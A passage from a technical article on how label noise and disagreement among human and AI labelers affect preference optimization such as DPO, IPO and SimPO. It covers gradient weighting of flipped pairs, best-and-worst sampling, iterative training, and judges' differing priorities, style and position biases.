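Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the better response leads by a quality gap g, the worse one wins with probability σ(−g). Such a label loses g units of quality, so the expected quality loss is g · σ(−g). At a gap of 0.1, almost half of the labels are wrong, but the expected loss is only 0.05. At a gap of 5, a wrong label loses far more quality but is so rare that the expected loss is 0.03. The expected loss peaks at 0.28, at a gap of about 1.3. Im and Li also analyze this kind of noise, in which flips concentrate on close pairs, and obtain the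 same guarantee with small corrections.

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, leads to a similar conclusion about training. They show that the model with the lowest DPO loss satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, which they assume to be independent. If coin tosses settle the near-ties, the same kinds of response land on both sides equally often. The ratio is then 1, and the model stays where it was. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen responses affected the result much more than the quality of the rejected ones. Reversing a near-tie hardly changes the quality of the chosen response.

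The evidence on whether labelers disagree on near-ties is mostly indirect. Hahm and colleagues' judges agreed on about three-quarters of all pairs, but on more than 99% of the most lopsided ones. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to compare simulated interviews and let both judges declare ties.

 

In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, the two judges gave the same verdict on 30.5% to 76.5% of comparisons, depending on which systems had written the interviews. They picked opposite winners on only 1% to 13.5%. In the remaining cases, one judge gave a tie and the other picked a winner. Forbidding ties would turn some of those cases into opposite verdicts.

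Judges also tend to score the two responses in a pair close together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges often gave chosen responses more than 8 out of 10, while two of the judges gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored GPT-4's preferred response strictly higher on only 50.1% of pairs, largely because of ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats agreement among annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is, and reward models trained with that signal beat ones trained only on which response won. This suggests that agreement is related to the size of the gap between responses.

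Chittepu and colleagues' UltraFeedback results count against the argument, because they suggest that labelers also disagree on seemingly clear pairs and that GPT-4 does not choose at random on close ones. Two equally good responses can still differ in length or tone, and a labeler that always picks the longer one in a tie trains the model to write longer responses.

### Training on pairs that no labeler has judged

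The Delta Learning Hypothesis holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between two responses even if it can already write one as good as the better of the two. Geng and colleagues create this delta with the size rule that Melikidze and colleagues describe, always labeling the larger model's response as the better one. Some of these labels will be wrong, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better response.

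Geng and colleagues tested the idea against the data behind Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model. Its developers had collected strong models' responses to 271,000 prompts and paid about $10,000 to have GPT-4o score them. Geng's team kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller one. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

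| Training data for DPO | How the winner was decided | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B | Larger model wins | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Larger model wins | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | Larger model wins | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The best unlabeled dataset did as well as Tülu 3's, although the 3-billion-parameter model that wrote its chosen responses scored only 57.5 itself. The two rows with the same Qwen responses are more informative about disagreement, because only the labels differ. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of these pairs. Using GPT-4o's labels, which reversed the other 19.5%, lowered the average score by half a point. Some individual benchmarks changed more. GPT-4o's labels raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common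 falsehoods, from 57.7 to 62.4, and lowered the score on the MATH benchmark from 42.6 to 40.6.

Further experiments confirm that the direction of the labels matters. Geng and colleagues trained a Llama model that normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per response. When they marked responses with three headings as better than responses with two, the trained model wrote 81. With the labels reversed it wrote 1, and when both responses had the same number of headings it stayed at 6. The model followed labels that were consistently reversed, even though it tolerated scattered errors in another experiment.

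They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. A student learns to prefer the answers of one teacher over those of a weaker teacher. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between the correct weights and those of the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Training can improve the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · s > 0

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers points along the student's own errors. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so s is usually close to zero and the first term decides. In one example the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. The geometry of this example implies that the teachers give different answers on about 44% of inputs, and that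 the stronger teacher is the wrong one on about 39% of those. The student therefore improves even though nearly four in ten of the informative labels are reversed.

Later work partly supports the hypothesis. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that pairs from two small reasoning models trained a student about as well as pairs of program-checked answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Melikidze and colleagues got their best average DPO result from unlabeled Qwen pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) combined such pairs with GPT-judged ones and found that the two kinds improved different skills.

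Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from seven Qwen models, and the results improved as the average gap between paired responses grew, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Two datasets made the student worse, and both paired the 72-billion-parameter model with one of the next two sizes down. The probability of both responses in a pair fell during training, so the researchers suspect that DPO taught the student to avoid responses better than its own. If they are right, close pairs sometimes affect training more than the near-tie argument implies.

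*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked labels based on model size against known answers. When exactly one response in a pair was correct, the labels were right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time for search tasks and about 66% for reasoning tasks. Such pairs made up less than a quarter of the data, and in most of the others both responses were wrong. The paper also reports that the delta between two search models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, did not improve a stronger student.

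The most serious challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a judge-labeled dataset with responses from many models and made versions that replaced those responses with ones from a single pair of models. Training on the original data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

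Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. If the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a share p_r, a program that looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

The number of pairs does not appear in this formula, so more data does not weaken the shortcut. Qwen3-4B, for instance, wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, but the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs in the original dataset. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of four students, but results stayed below those from judge-labeled data.

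These results do not refute Geng and colleagues' relabeling experiment. Curci and colleagues changed the responses along with the labels, so their 4.94-point difference does not measure the harm from wrong labels. It does show that the absence of a labeler can leave a pattern in the data that averaging cannot remove.

### What the view has to assume

The shrinkage formula requires the same flip rate for every kind of pair. Suppose instead that a labeler reverses 65% of labels on one-third of the pairs, perhaps those where the better response is much shorter, and 5% on the rest. The overall flip rate is still 25%. On the affected third, however, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.38, so the labels usually favor the worse response, and more data only reinforces the error. Im and Li remark that their theorem should also hold when flip probabilities vary, with e as the average. The example shows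 that this can hold only if the variation is unrelated to the pairs' content.

Some evidence suggests that differences between judges are not random. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges score the same outputs and also ran a single judge ten times. The typical spread between judges was two to four times the spread between runs. Part of that spread doesn't affect which response wins a pair. One judge's average faithfulness score was 0.898 and another's was 0.823, but a judge that scores both responses higher by the same amount still picks the same winner. Only differences that favor one response over the other can change the winner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and conflicting values among the influences on real labels. Fatigue may cause random errors,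 but instructions and values shift many labels in the same direction.

The view also assumes that the model learns general rules and does not memorize individual pairs. Averaging works only if thousands of pairs reflect the same rule, so that the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. A model with billions of parameters can learn each pair separately and fit the wrong labels as closely as the right ones. Both proofs exclude this by limiting the length of training. Im and Li stop training while the loss is still near its starting value, and Geng and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" after which the student begins to learn its teachers' errors.

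## The case that preference optimization amplifies the disagreement

The opposing view concerns training after the early stage that the robustness proofs cover. As a model learns which responses are better, the DPO loss gives less weight to pairs whose labels fit what the model has learned and more weight to pairs whose labels contradict it. If the contradicting labels are the labeler's mistakes, most of the training signal comes from them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *ROPO* and warn that DPO's weighting may amplify the impact of noise.

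Two common practices could add to the effect. Many projects pair the responses that a labeler scores highest and lowest, which also selects for that labeler's errors. Some then repeat this for several rounds with the same labeler.

### How DPO weights a flipped pair

The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(m), where m is the implicit margin toward the labeled winner. Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so m changes only through the two responses' log-probabilities under the model in training. The chain rule then gives the gradient for one pair:

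∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻ | x) ]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(−m) weights this pair's contribution to the update. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, deliberately included this weight. In their experiments, a version without it could make the language model degenerate. They say it gives "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", which assumes the label is right. On a flipped pair, the model's estimate may be right and the label wrong, but the weight is still high.

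If training has taught the model to favor better responses by a margin M, a correctly labeled pair has m = M and a flipped pair has m = −M. The flipped pair's weight is therefore e^M times as large.

| Learned margin M | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Flipped labels' share of all weight, if 25% are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 48% |
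| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 95% |

At a margin of 2, a flipped label has about seven times the weight of a correct one, so the flipped quarter of the dataset supplies 71% of the total weight. Response length can add to this imbalance. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that DPO doesn't divide a response's log-probability by its length, so pairs of long responses get larger updates. Labeling errors would therefore count for more on long responses than on short ones.

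### Where the pulls balance

The table seems to suggest that training must eventually reverse itself, but it would have to reach those margins first. If all pairs were alike and the model could learn only one margin for all of them, the two pulls would cancel when

(1 − e) · σ(−M) = e · σ(M)

where e is the flip rate. The solution is M = ln((1 − e)/e), which for e = 0.25 is ln 3, or about 1.1. Below that margin the correct labels pull harder in total, and above it the flipped ones do. Training settles at 1.1 and never gets to the rows for 2 and 4. The direction survives, and by a comfortable distance: with β = 0.1, a margin of 1.1 means that the odds of the better response have risen about 59,000-fold relative to the reference model.

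Because flipped pairs get extra weight, the loss settles at the observed win rate of 75%, which is the shrunken preference described earlier. Liang and colleagues derive the same shrinkage and conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant. Part of the dispute is over what "noise-tolerant" means. Liang and colleagues require the learned probability to stay the same under noise, whereas those who call DPO tolerant require only that the model still prefer the better response.

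In this simple setting, flipped labels also limit how far the margin can grow. With perfectly clean labels there is no balance point, so the margin can grow indefinitely. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) report a result consistent with this in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. When they swapped 10% or 30% of the labels on a movie-review task, the model moved away from its reference model more slowly over one pass through the data than it did with the original labels.

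The weighting hardly matters for close pairs. If the better response would win 60% of the time under an ideal labeler and 30% of the labels are flipped, the observed win rate is 54% and the best margin is 0.16. A label favoring the worse response then has only 1.17 times the weight of a label favoring the better one. The sevenfold difference applies to pairs for which the model has learned a large margin.

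Liang and colleagues' measurements suggest that such separation is incomplete in practice. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on the summarization dataset TL;DR after flipping some labels at random, then examined the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. These pairs also have the highest weight, since a pair's weight is 1 − e^(−loss). About 34% of them had flipped labels, so most of the highest-weight pairs kept the dataset's own labels, though some of those labels were probably wrong too.

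### When the flipped labels can win

The margin balances at 1.1 because correct and flipped pairs have to share it. A large model can give different pairs different margins, so this balance need not hold.

One way preference optimization could amplify the disagreement is by learning pairs individually, with no second label to contradict a wrong one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why DPO is vulnerable here. If people prefer one response 80% of the time but the dataset contains a single comparison, the observed preference is 100% for whichever response won. The best margin for that pair is then infinite, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model, whatever its weight β, no longer restrains the result.

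One demonstration used a toy policy that chose among three options. The dataset contained one comparison for each pair of options, and one option won both of its comparisons. DPO moved all the probability to that option at every penalty strength tested. If the labeler had been wrong about the winner, the policy would have become just as certain of the wrong option.

Under these conditions, a correct pair loses weight as soon as the model learns the general rule that covers it, while a flipped pair keeps nearly full weight until the model has learned it as an exception. Late in training, flipped pairs therefore contribute most of the gradient, as critics of the weighting fear. Liang and colleagues found that the losses on flipped and unflipped pairs grew more alike from the first pass through the data to the second, which is consistent with the model learning the flipped pairs as exceptions.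 The two passes aren't fully comparable, however, because the second used the model produced by the first as its reference, which reset the margins to zero.

The amplification argument also depends on memorized errors carrying over to similar prompts. If learning a flipped pair changed only the model's answer to that exact prompt, it would do little harm, because few users would notice. Neither the gradient nor the toy experiment shows how far the change carries over.

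The second possibility, flips that share a pattern, needs no memorization. Return to the labeler that reverses 65% of labels on one-third of the pairs, those where the better response is much shorter, and 5% on the rest. While the model treats all pairs alike, it settles at the same margin of 1.1, since the overall flip rate is 25%. But the pulls cancel only across the dataset as a whole. The net pull per pair, counting a pull toward the better response as positive, is

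- 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.65 × 0.75 = −0.40 on the affected third
- 0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 0.75 = +0.20 on the other two-thirds

All the remaining gradient therefore trains the model to tell the two groups apart. At the start of training, when every weight was 0.5, the net gradient on the affected third was −0.15. The weighting has made the gradient toward the labeler's bias 2.7 times as strong. Once the model can recognize the affected pairs, its margin on them settles at ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62. With β = 0.1, that margin multiplies the odds of the worse response by nearly 500.

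This is the most convincing version of the case, because it works with ordinary generalization and more data makes the problem worse. A model can also carry a pattern well beyond anything in its training pairs, as Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings showed.

### IPO, SimPO and losses that discount contradictions

Other losses weight flipped pairs differently. Azar and colleagues designed IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) to stop the margin from growing without limit. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls every pair's margin toward the same fixed target. On DPO's scale that target is 1/2, and the weight on a pair with margin m is proportional to 1/2 − m.

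Under IPO, a flipped pair has three times the weight of a correct one at a learned margin of 0.25, and at 0.5 the correct pairs have no weight. IPO therefore gives flipped pairs more relative weight than DPO does, but it also limits how large a margin any pair can reach. With 25% flips, the opposing gradients balance at a margin of 0.25, and a flipped pair that the model learns individually stops at 0.5 in the wrong direction. With β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the worse response by about 150, whereas DPO has no limit.

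A drawback of the fixed target is that a near-tie with an arbitrary label gets the same target as a pair with an obvious winner. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that a fixed target strengthens the training signal on hard pairs, whose true margin is below the target, and weakens it on easy ones.

Meng and colleagues' SimPO drops the reference model. Its margin m is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, multiplied by β. The weight is σ(γ − m), where γ is a target margin that they usually set between 0.5 and 1.5. A pair that has just reached the target still has a weight of 0.5, the same as a pair at the start of DPO training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) criticizes SimPO for continuing to push on pairs that the model already ranks as labeled, because this drives the model toward extreme confidence whether or not the chosen response is factually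 sound.

With γ = 1 and a learned margin of 2, SimPO gives correct pairs a weight of 0.27 and flipped pairs a weight of 0.95. The ratio is about half of DPO's, but both weights are larger, and the margin at which correct and flipped pairs balance at 25% flips rises to 1.78. SimPO's margins also don't have to start at zero. If the starting model already gives the better response a higher probability per token, a flipped pair outweighs a correct one from the first step.

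| Loss | Weight of a pair with margin m toward its label | Balance point at 25% flips | Limit for one pair learned individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 1.10 | None |
| IPO | 1/2 − m | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | σ(1 − m) | 1.78 | None |

SimPO's margins are on a per-token scale, so its row is comparable with the other two only in form.

A loss can also remove the extra weight on contradictions. Dr. DPO, a variant by Wu and colleagues, multiplies each pair's weight by a factor that falls as the label becomes less likely under the model. At its default setting, the product is proportional to σ(m) · σ(−m), which is the same for m = 2 and m = −2. A flipped pair and a correct one therefore get equal weight, and the majority label wins whenever fewer than half the labels are flipped. Liang and colleagues add a term with the same weighting to the DPO loss.

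Amplification through the gradient thus depends on the chosen loss. Developers can switch it off, but they lose some informative examples by doing so. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) observe in *Learning Where It Matters* that a low-margin pair may be mislabeled or may be an informative hard example, and that the margin alone can't distinguish the two. Discounting labels that contradict the majority also fails when the majority is wrong. On the third of pairs where 65% of labels are wrong, a model trained with a loss that follows the majority will learn the error more completely than one trained with DPO.

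### Selecting the best and worst of several samples

The second mechanism operates before training begins. To build on-policy pairs, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train. They scored the responses with PairRM, then used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. A labeler's score reflects both quality and error, so the highest-scoring of five responses is likely to have had some error in its favor.

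Suppose a labeler likes headings and scores five responses as follows.

| Response | True quality | Labeler's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, few headings | 7.0 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| B, many headings | 6.5 | +1.5 | 8.0 |
| C, some headings | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| D, some headings | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| E, no headings | 4.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 |

The errors average zero over the five responses. The selected pair is B over E, and the label is correct. But of the 4.5-point gap between their scores, 2.5 points come from error and 2.0 from quality. The best response, A, drops out of the dataset. A second labeler without the bias toward headings would also prefer B to E, so relabeling this pair would show no disagreement, even though that labeler would have picked A as the best of the five. Flip rates measured on finished pairs therefore miss this effect.

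The size of the effect follows from the normal model used earlier, in which a labeler matches the truth on about 82% of random pairs, and quality accounts for 70% of the variance in its scores and error for 30%. The expected score gap is 1.13 standard deviations between two random responses and 2.33 between the highest- and lowest-scoring of five. Both parts of the gap roughly double, with the part due to error rising from 0.34 to 0.70 and the part due to quality from 0.79 to 1.63.

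The wider gap also raises the chance that the chosen response is truly the better one, from 82% to about 97%. Best-and-worst sampling therefore produces fewer wrong labels, while each pair trains the model more strongly toward the labeler's preferences. Random errors average out across pairs, but if the labeler consistently favors headings or length, every pair reinforces that preference.

In this model, selection leaves the error's share of the gap at 30%, but two other things can raise it. Samples from a single model tend to resemble one another, and if their quality varies no more than the labeler's errors do, half of every score gap is error. The labeler may also make rare but large mistakes, which become easier to find as the number of samples grows.

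*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyzes such rare mistakes in mathematical training, where a program or reward model checks the answers. A prompt enters the dataset only if at least one sample passes and at least one fails. Drawing more samples brings in harder prompts, on which a pass is more likely to be a false positive. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 91% of the passes are false. The problem yields a passing answer only 4% of the time with 4 samples but about half the time with 64, and the "chosen" answer is usually wrong. Drawing more samples therefore makes the labels less reliable here, the opposite of what happened in the normal model.

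### Repeating the process over several rounds

When on-policy training runs in rounds, each round's model often becomes the reference model for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that this can spread errors, because a bias learned from noisy labels in one round becomes part of the next round's objective.

The formula for the ideal model shows how this accumulates. If a labeler's preferences correspond to a fixed reward r, the first round's ideal model is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), where π₀ is the starting model. Making this the new reference and training again multiplies it by exp(r/β) once more. After k rounds,

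π_k(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( k · r(x, y)/β )

Five rounds at β = 0.1 thus have the same ideal result as one round at β = 0.02. Each round's penalty limits only the distance from the previous round's model, so the total distance can keep growing. If the labeler gives an extra 0.1 of reward for a useless stylistic feature, the odds of that feature rise by a factor of 2.7 after one round and 148 after five. Real quality accumulates in the same way, at least while the model can still improve. Once its responses are all about equally good, selection depends mostly on the labeler's tastes. If every round keeps the original reference model instead, the ideal result is the same each time, so nothing accumulates.

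Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental test in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then trained it with repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

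Superstitious optimism held steady or grew in most configurations when each round continued from the previous round's model and also used that model as the reference. In some runs, a trait reached an extreme. Responses mostly stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round in one example. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

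Carrying the model over therefore mattered most, as the formula suggests. Neither repetition alone nor training on a model's own writing was enough. In a related setup without rejected responses, where models trained on documents written by their predecessors, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

Roe and colleagues use no outside labeler. The latest model's response always wins, so the preference favors the trait by design, however strong the trait becomes. A reward model's standard stays fixed and might start to penalize a trait that became extreme. The experiment shows that repeated DPO can compound a consistent preference, but not how quickly a model drifts toward the particular preferences of ArmoRM or PairRM.

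No one appears to have published a measurement of whether a labeler's particular preferences accumulate over rounds of training. It would require training two copies of a model for several rounds, each with a different labeler, and having both labelers score every round's responses. If those preferences accumulate, each copy's scores should rise faster under its own labeler than under the other. If the scores rose at similar rates under both, training would mostly be reinforcing preferences that the labelers share.

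## The case that labelers apply different standards

A third view is that many flipped labels come from differences in what the labelers reward. Under the averaging and amplification views, these flips are mistakes. Two teachers can notice the same strengths and faults in an essay and still grade it differently because one cares more about argument and the other about spelling. If labelers differ in this way, more data will not show which label is right, and a developer who replaces GPT-4 with ArmoRM changes the target of training.

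If labelers apply different standards, their disagreements should follow identifiable features of the responses. Such a pattern is not enough to show that their standards differ, however, because errors can also be systematic. A judge that always prefers whichever response comes first is predictable, but its preference doesn't reflect a value. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators, separates systematic from random variation and lists both preferences and errors among the annotator's contributions to disagreement.

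### A safety rating that contradicts the labels

The most direct evidence on UltraFeedback comes from *Helpful or Safe?*, where ArmoRM's general score matched about three-quarters of the stored labels and its safety rating matched fewer than half. GPT-4 had scored the responses on four qualities, which did not include safety. Binarizing the labels meant choosing one winner per pair, even when the more helpful response was also the riskier one. The paper concludes that the labels are consistent with one trade-off between helpfulness and safety, which a scorer reproduces if it leans toward helpfulness but not if it leans toward safety.

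Both scores come from the same frozen network, so differences in model size or pretraining cannot explain why they pick different winners. Only the final layers differ, and those depend on the ratings they learned to predict. Wang and colleagues trained the safety score on 30,000 BeaverTails examples marked safe or unsafe.

The evidence is still thin. The safety rating matched the label on 45.2% of 500 pairs, or 226 pairs, which is 24 fewer than expected by chance. Suppose the rating opposes the label on a share c of pairs and is unrelated to it on the rest. Then (1 − c)/2 = 0.452, so c is about 10%, though sampling error alone allows anything from 1% to 18%. Conflicts between helpfulness and safety may therefore affect far fewer pairs than the roughly one quarter whose labels flip between general-purpose labelers.

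The safety ratings also come from a single scorer trained on one outside dataset. When both responses are harmless, as with two soup recipes, the scorer still rates one higher, possibly because of its length or tone. Repeating the comparison with a second scorer trained on different data would show whether the result reflects safety or is specific to this scorer.

Labelers can apply different standards even when they rate qualities with the same name. ArmoRM has one helpfulness rating from UltraFeedback and another from HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings and 200 annotators in the United States produced the HelpSteer ratings, following different instructions.

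### Why people disagree about the same responses

Researchers have studied the causes of disagreement most closely in human annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that keep each annotator's judgment: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, and left out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

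The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. The categories' shares add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | Class | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Response style | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | Response style | 20% | 32% |
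| Aesthetic taste | Response style | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Response style | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | Task | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | Refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Refusals | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Refusals | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | Refusals | 4% | 4% |
| Factual errors and broken output | Errors | 14% | 24% |

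More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors on which sensible people can differ, such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, so Zhang and colleagues reject "simple noise" as an explanation. Near-ties are also a poor explanation for the strongest disagreements, in which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. These made up 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

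The sorting itself depends on judgment. When three of the researchers categorized 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6. Also, a difference in length between two responses does not prove that length decided anyone's vote.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that labels also depend on the kind of annotator. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every MultiPref pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two members of each group agreed, the groups chose opposite responses 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the groups' majority labels differed about as often when the models that wrote the responses were closely matched (48.1%) as when they were far apart (51.4%). This weakens the explanation that disagreements come from near-ties, although two models can be far apart on average and still write responses of similar quality to a given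 prompt.

AI labelers often pick a winner on these divided pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a judge using the Arena-Hard prompt declared a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and on 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed. On divided pairs where one response complied with a request from a harmlessness dataset and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. The size of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model's score gap distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones no better than chance. An AI labeler can therefore give a confident label to a pair on which people would have chosen differently.

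### Shared observations, different priorities

If labelers disagree because they hold different values, we would expect them to describe the responses in the same way and still choose different winners. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this pattern in 21 judges, using 50,013 response pairs from 17 sources, including UltraFeedback. Each judge chose an overall winner and said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness or detail. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

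Overall, two judges agreed on the winner 74.0% of the time, so they again disagreed about a quarter of the time. For the attribute comparison, the researchers excluded two judges badly affected by response order and kept only answers that stayed the same in both orders. The remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they picked the same winner and on 85.9% when they picked different ones. In one example, they split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent answer found the other more insightful.

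To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's overall choices from its attribute judgments:

P(judge j picks response A) = σ(bⱼ + wⱼ · dⱼ)

Here dⱼ lists the judge's attribute comparisons, wⱼ holds one weight per attribute, and bⱼ is a constant. The weights describe the judge's choices and may not reflect its internal computation. They were stable for any one judge, with reliability of at least 0.91 between halves of the data, but correlated at only 0.61 between judges. Fitting every judge's choices to one common set of attribute judgments gave a correlation of 0.58, so the differences in weights do not come from differences in the judges' attribute comparisons. Gemma-3-27B's weight for empathy, for example, was larger than its weight for correctness.

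Different priorities explain only part of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments fixed and learned new weights for them from each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, which removed about a sixth of the disagreement. A more flexible formula might remove more, but some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from errors by the judges or in the labels.

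When two judges picked different winners, their agreement on factual questions was also well below the 85.9% average. They agreed only 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% of the time on which response was more factually accurate. Judges should agree on these questions even if their priorities differ.

### Style and response order

Length is a plausible source of systematic disagreement because preference datasets differ in whether longer responses tend to win. In Cao and colleagues' collection, the more verbose response tended to win in the Nectar dataset and lose in PPE Best-of-K. Reward models trained separately on the two could be expected to disagree whenever a pair of responses differs mainly in length.

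Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges to compare models' responses on five criteria and then overall. Averaged over four judges, the models' style scores correlated with their overall scores at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The researchers also altered one model's responses and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in each response lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

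All four judges had this tendency, so it cannot explain much of the disagreement among them. It could help explain why a judge disagrees with ArmoRM, whose developers removed the correlation between its ratings and verbosity.

Swapping the order of two responses reverses a judge's preference about as often as changing the labeler does. Jha ran three open judges on 2,500 MultiPref pairs each, in both orders. The preferred response changed on 44.6% of pairs for one Qwen model, 24.5% for another and 23.7% for a Gemma model. Changing the output format from a JSON object to a bare token also changed verdicts. One judge repeated its earlier five-point verdict on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. Of the reversals, 146 went from response A to response B and three went from B to A.

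Position bias in AI judges is systematic, but it doesn't reflect a standard of quality. Its effect on a dataset depends on how the developer orders the responses in each pair. If the order is random, position is unrelated to content, so the resulting errors behave like randomly flipped labels. If one model's responses always come first, a bias toward the first response favors that model throughout the dataset. ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward avoid the problem by scoring each response separately.

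### Social bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models for social bias and analyzed five in depth, including ArmoRM and the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward. One test used 2,123 pairs of sentence continuations, each with one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical option. The leading models tended to avoid the stereotype on race and religion but favored it on gender and profession. Averaging over the four categories could make a model with opposite biases look neutral.

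In another test, the two texts differed only in a pronoun. The direction of the gender bias varied between models, so two labelers can prefer different texts because of that one word. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) but worse at avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37).

On 1,183 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, Skywork-Reward preferred the safe response 92.2% of the time and ArmoRM 84.8%, so they must have disagreed on at least 7.4% of the pairs. It is unclear from these rates whether ArmoRM failed to detect the unsafe content or gave more weight to helpfulness.

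An apparent difference in values can also come from how the test prompts the model. One 70-billion-parameter reward model preferred the morally acceptable action in 39.4% of a set of everyday moral comparisons, but in 99.6% when the prompt gave explicit instructions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore warn against treating differences on that test as differences in ethical judgment.

### Training data and base models

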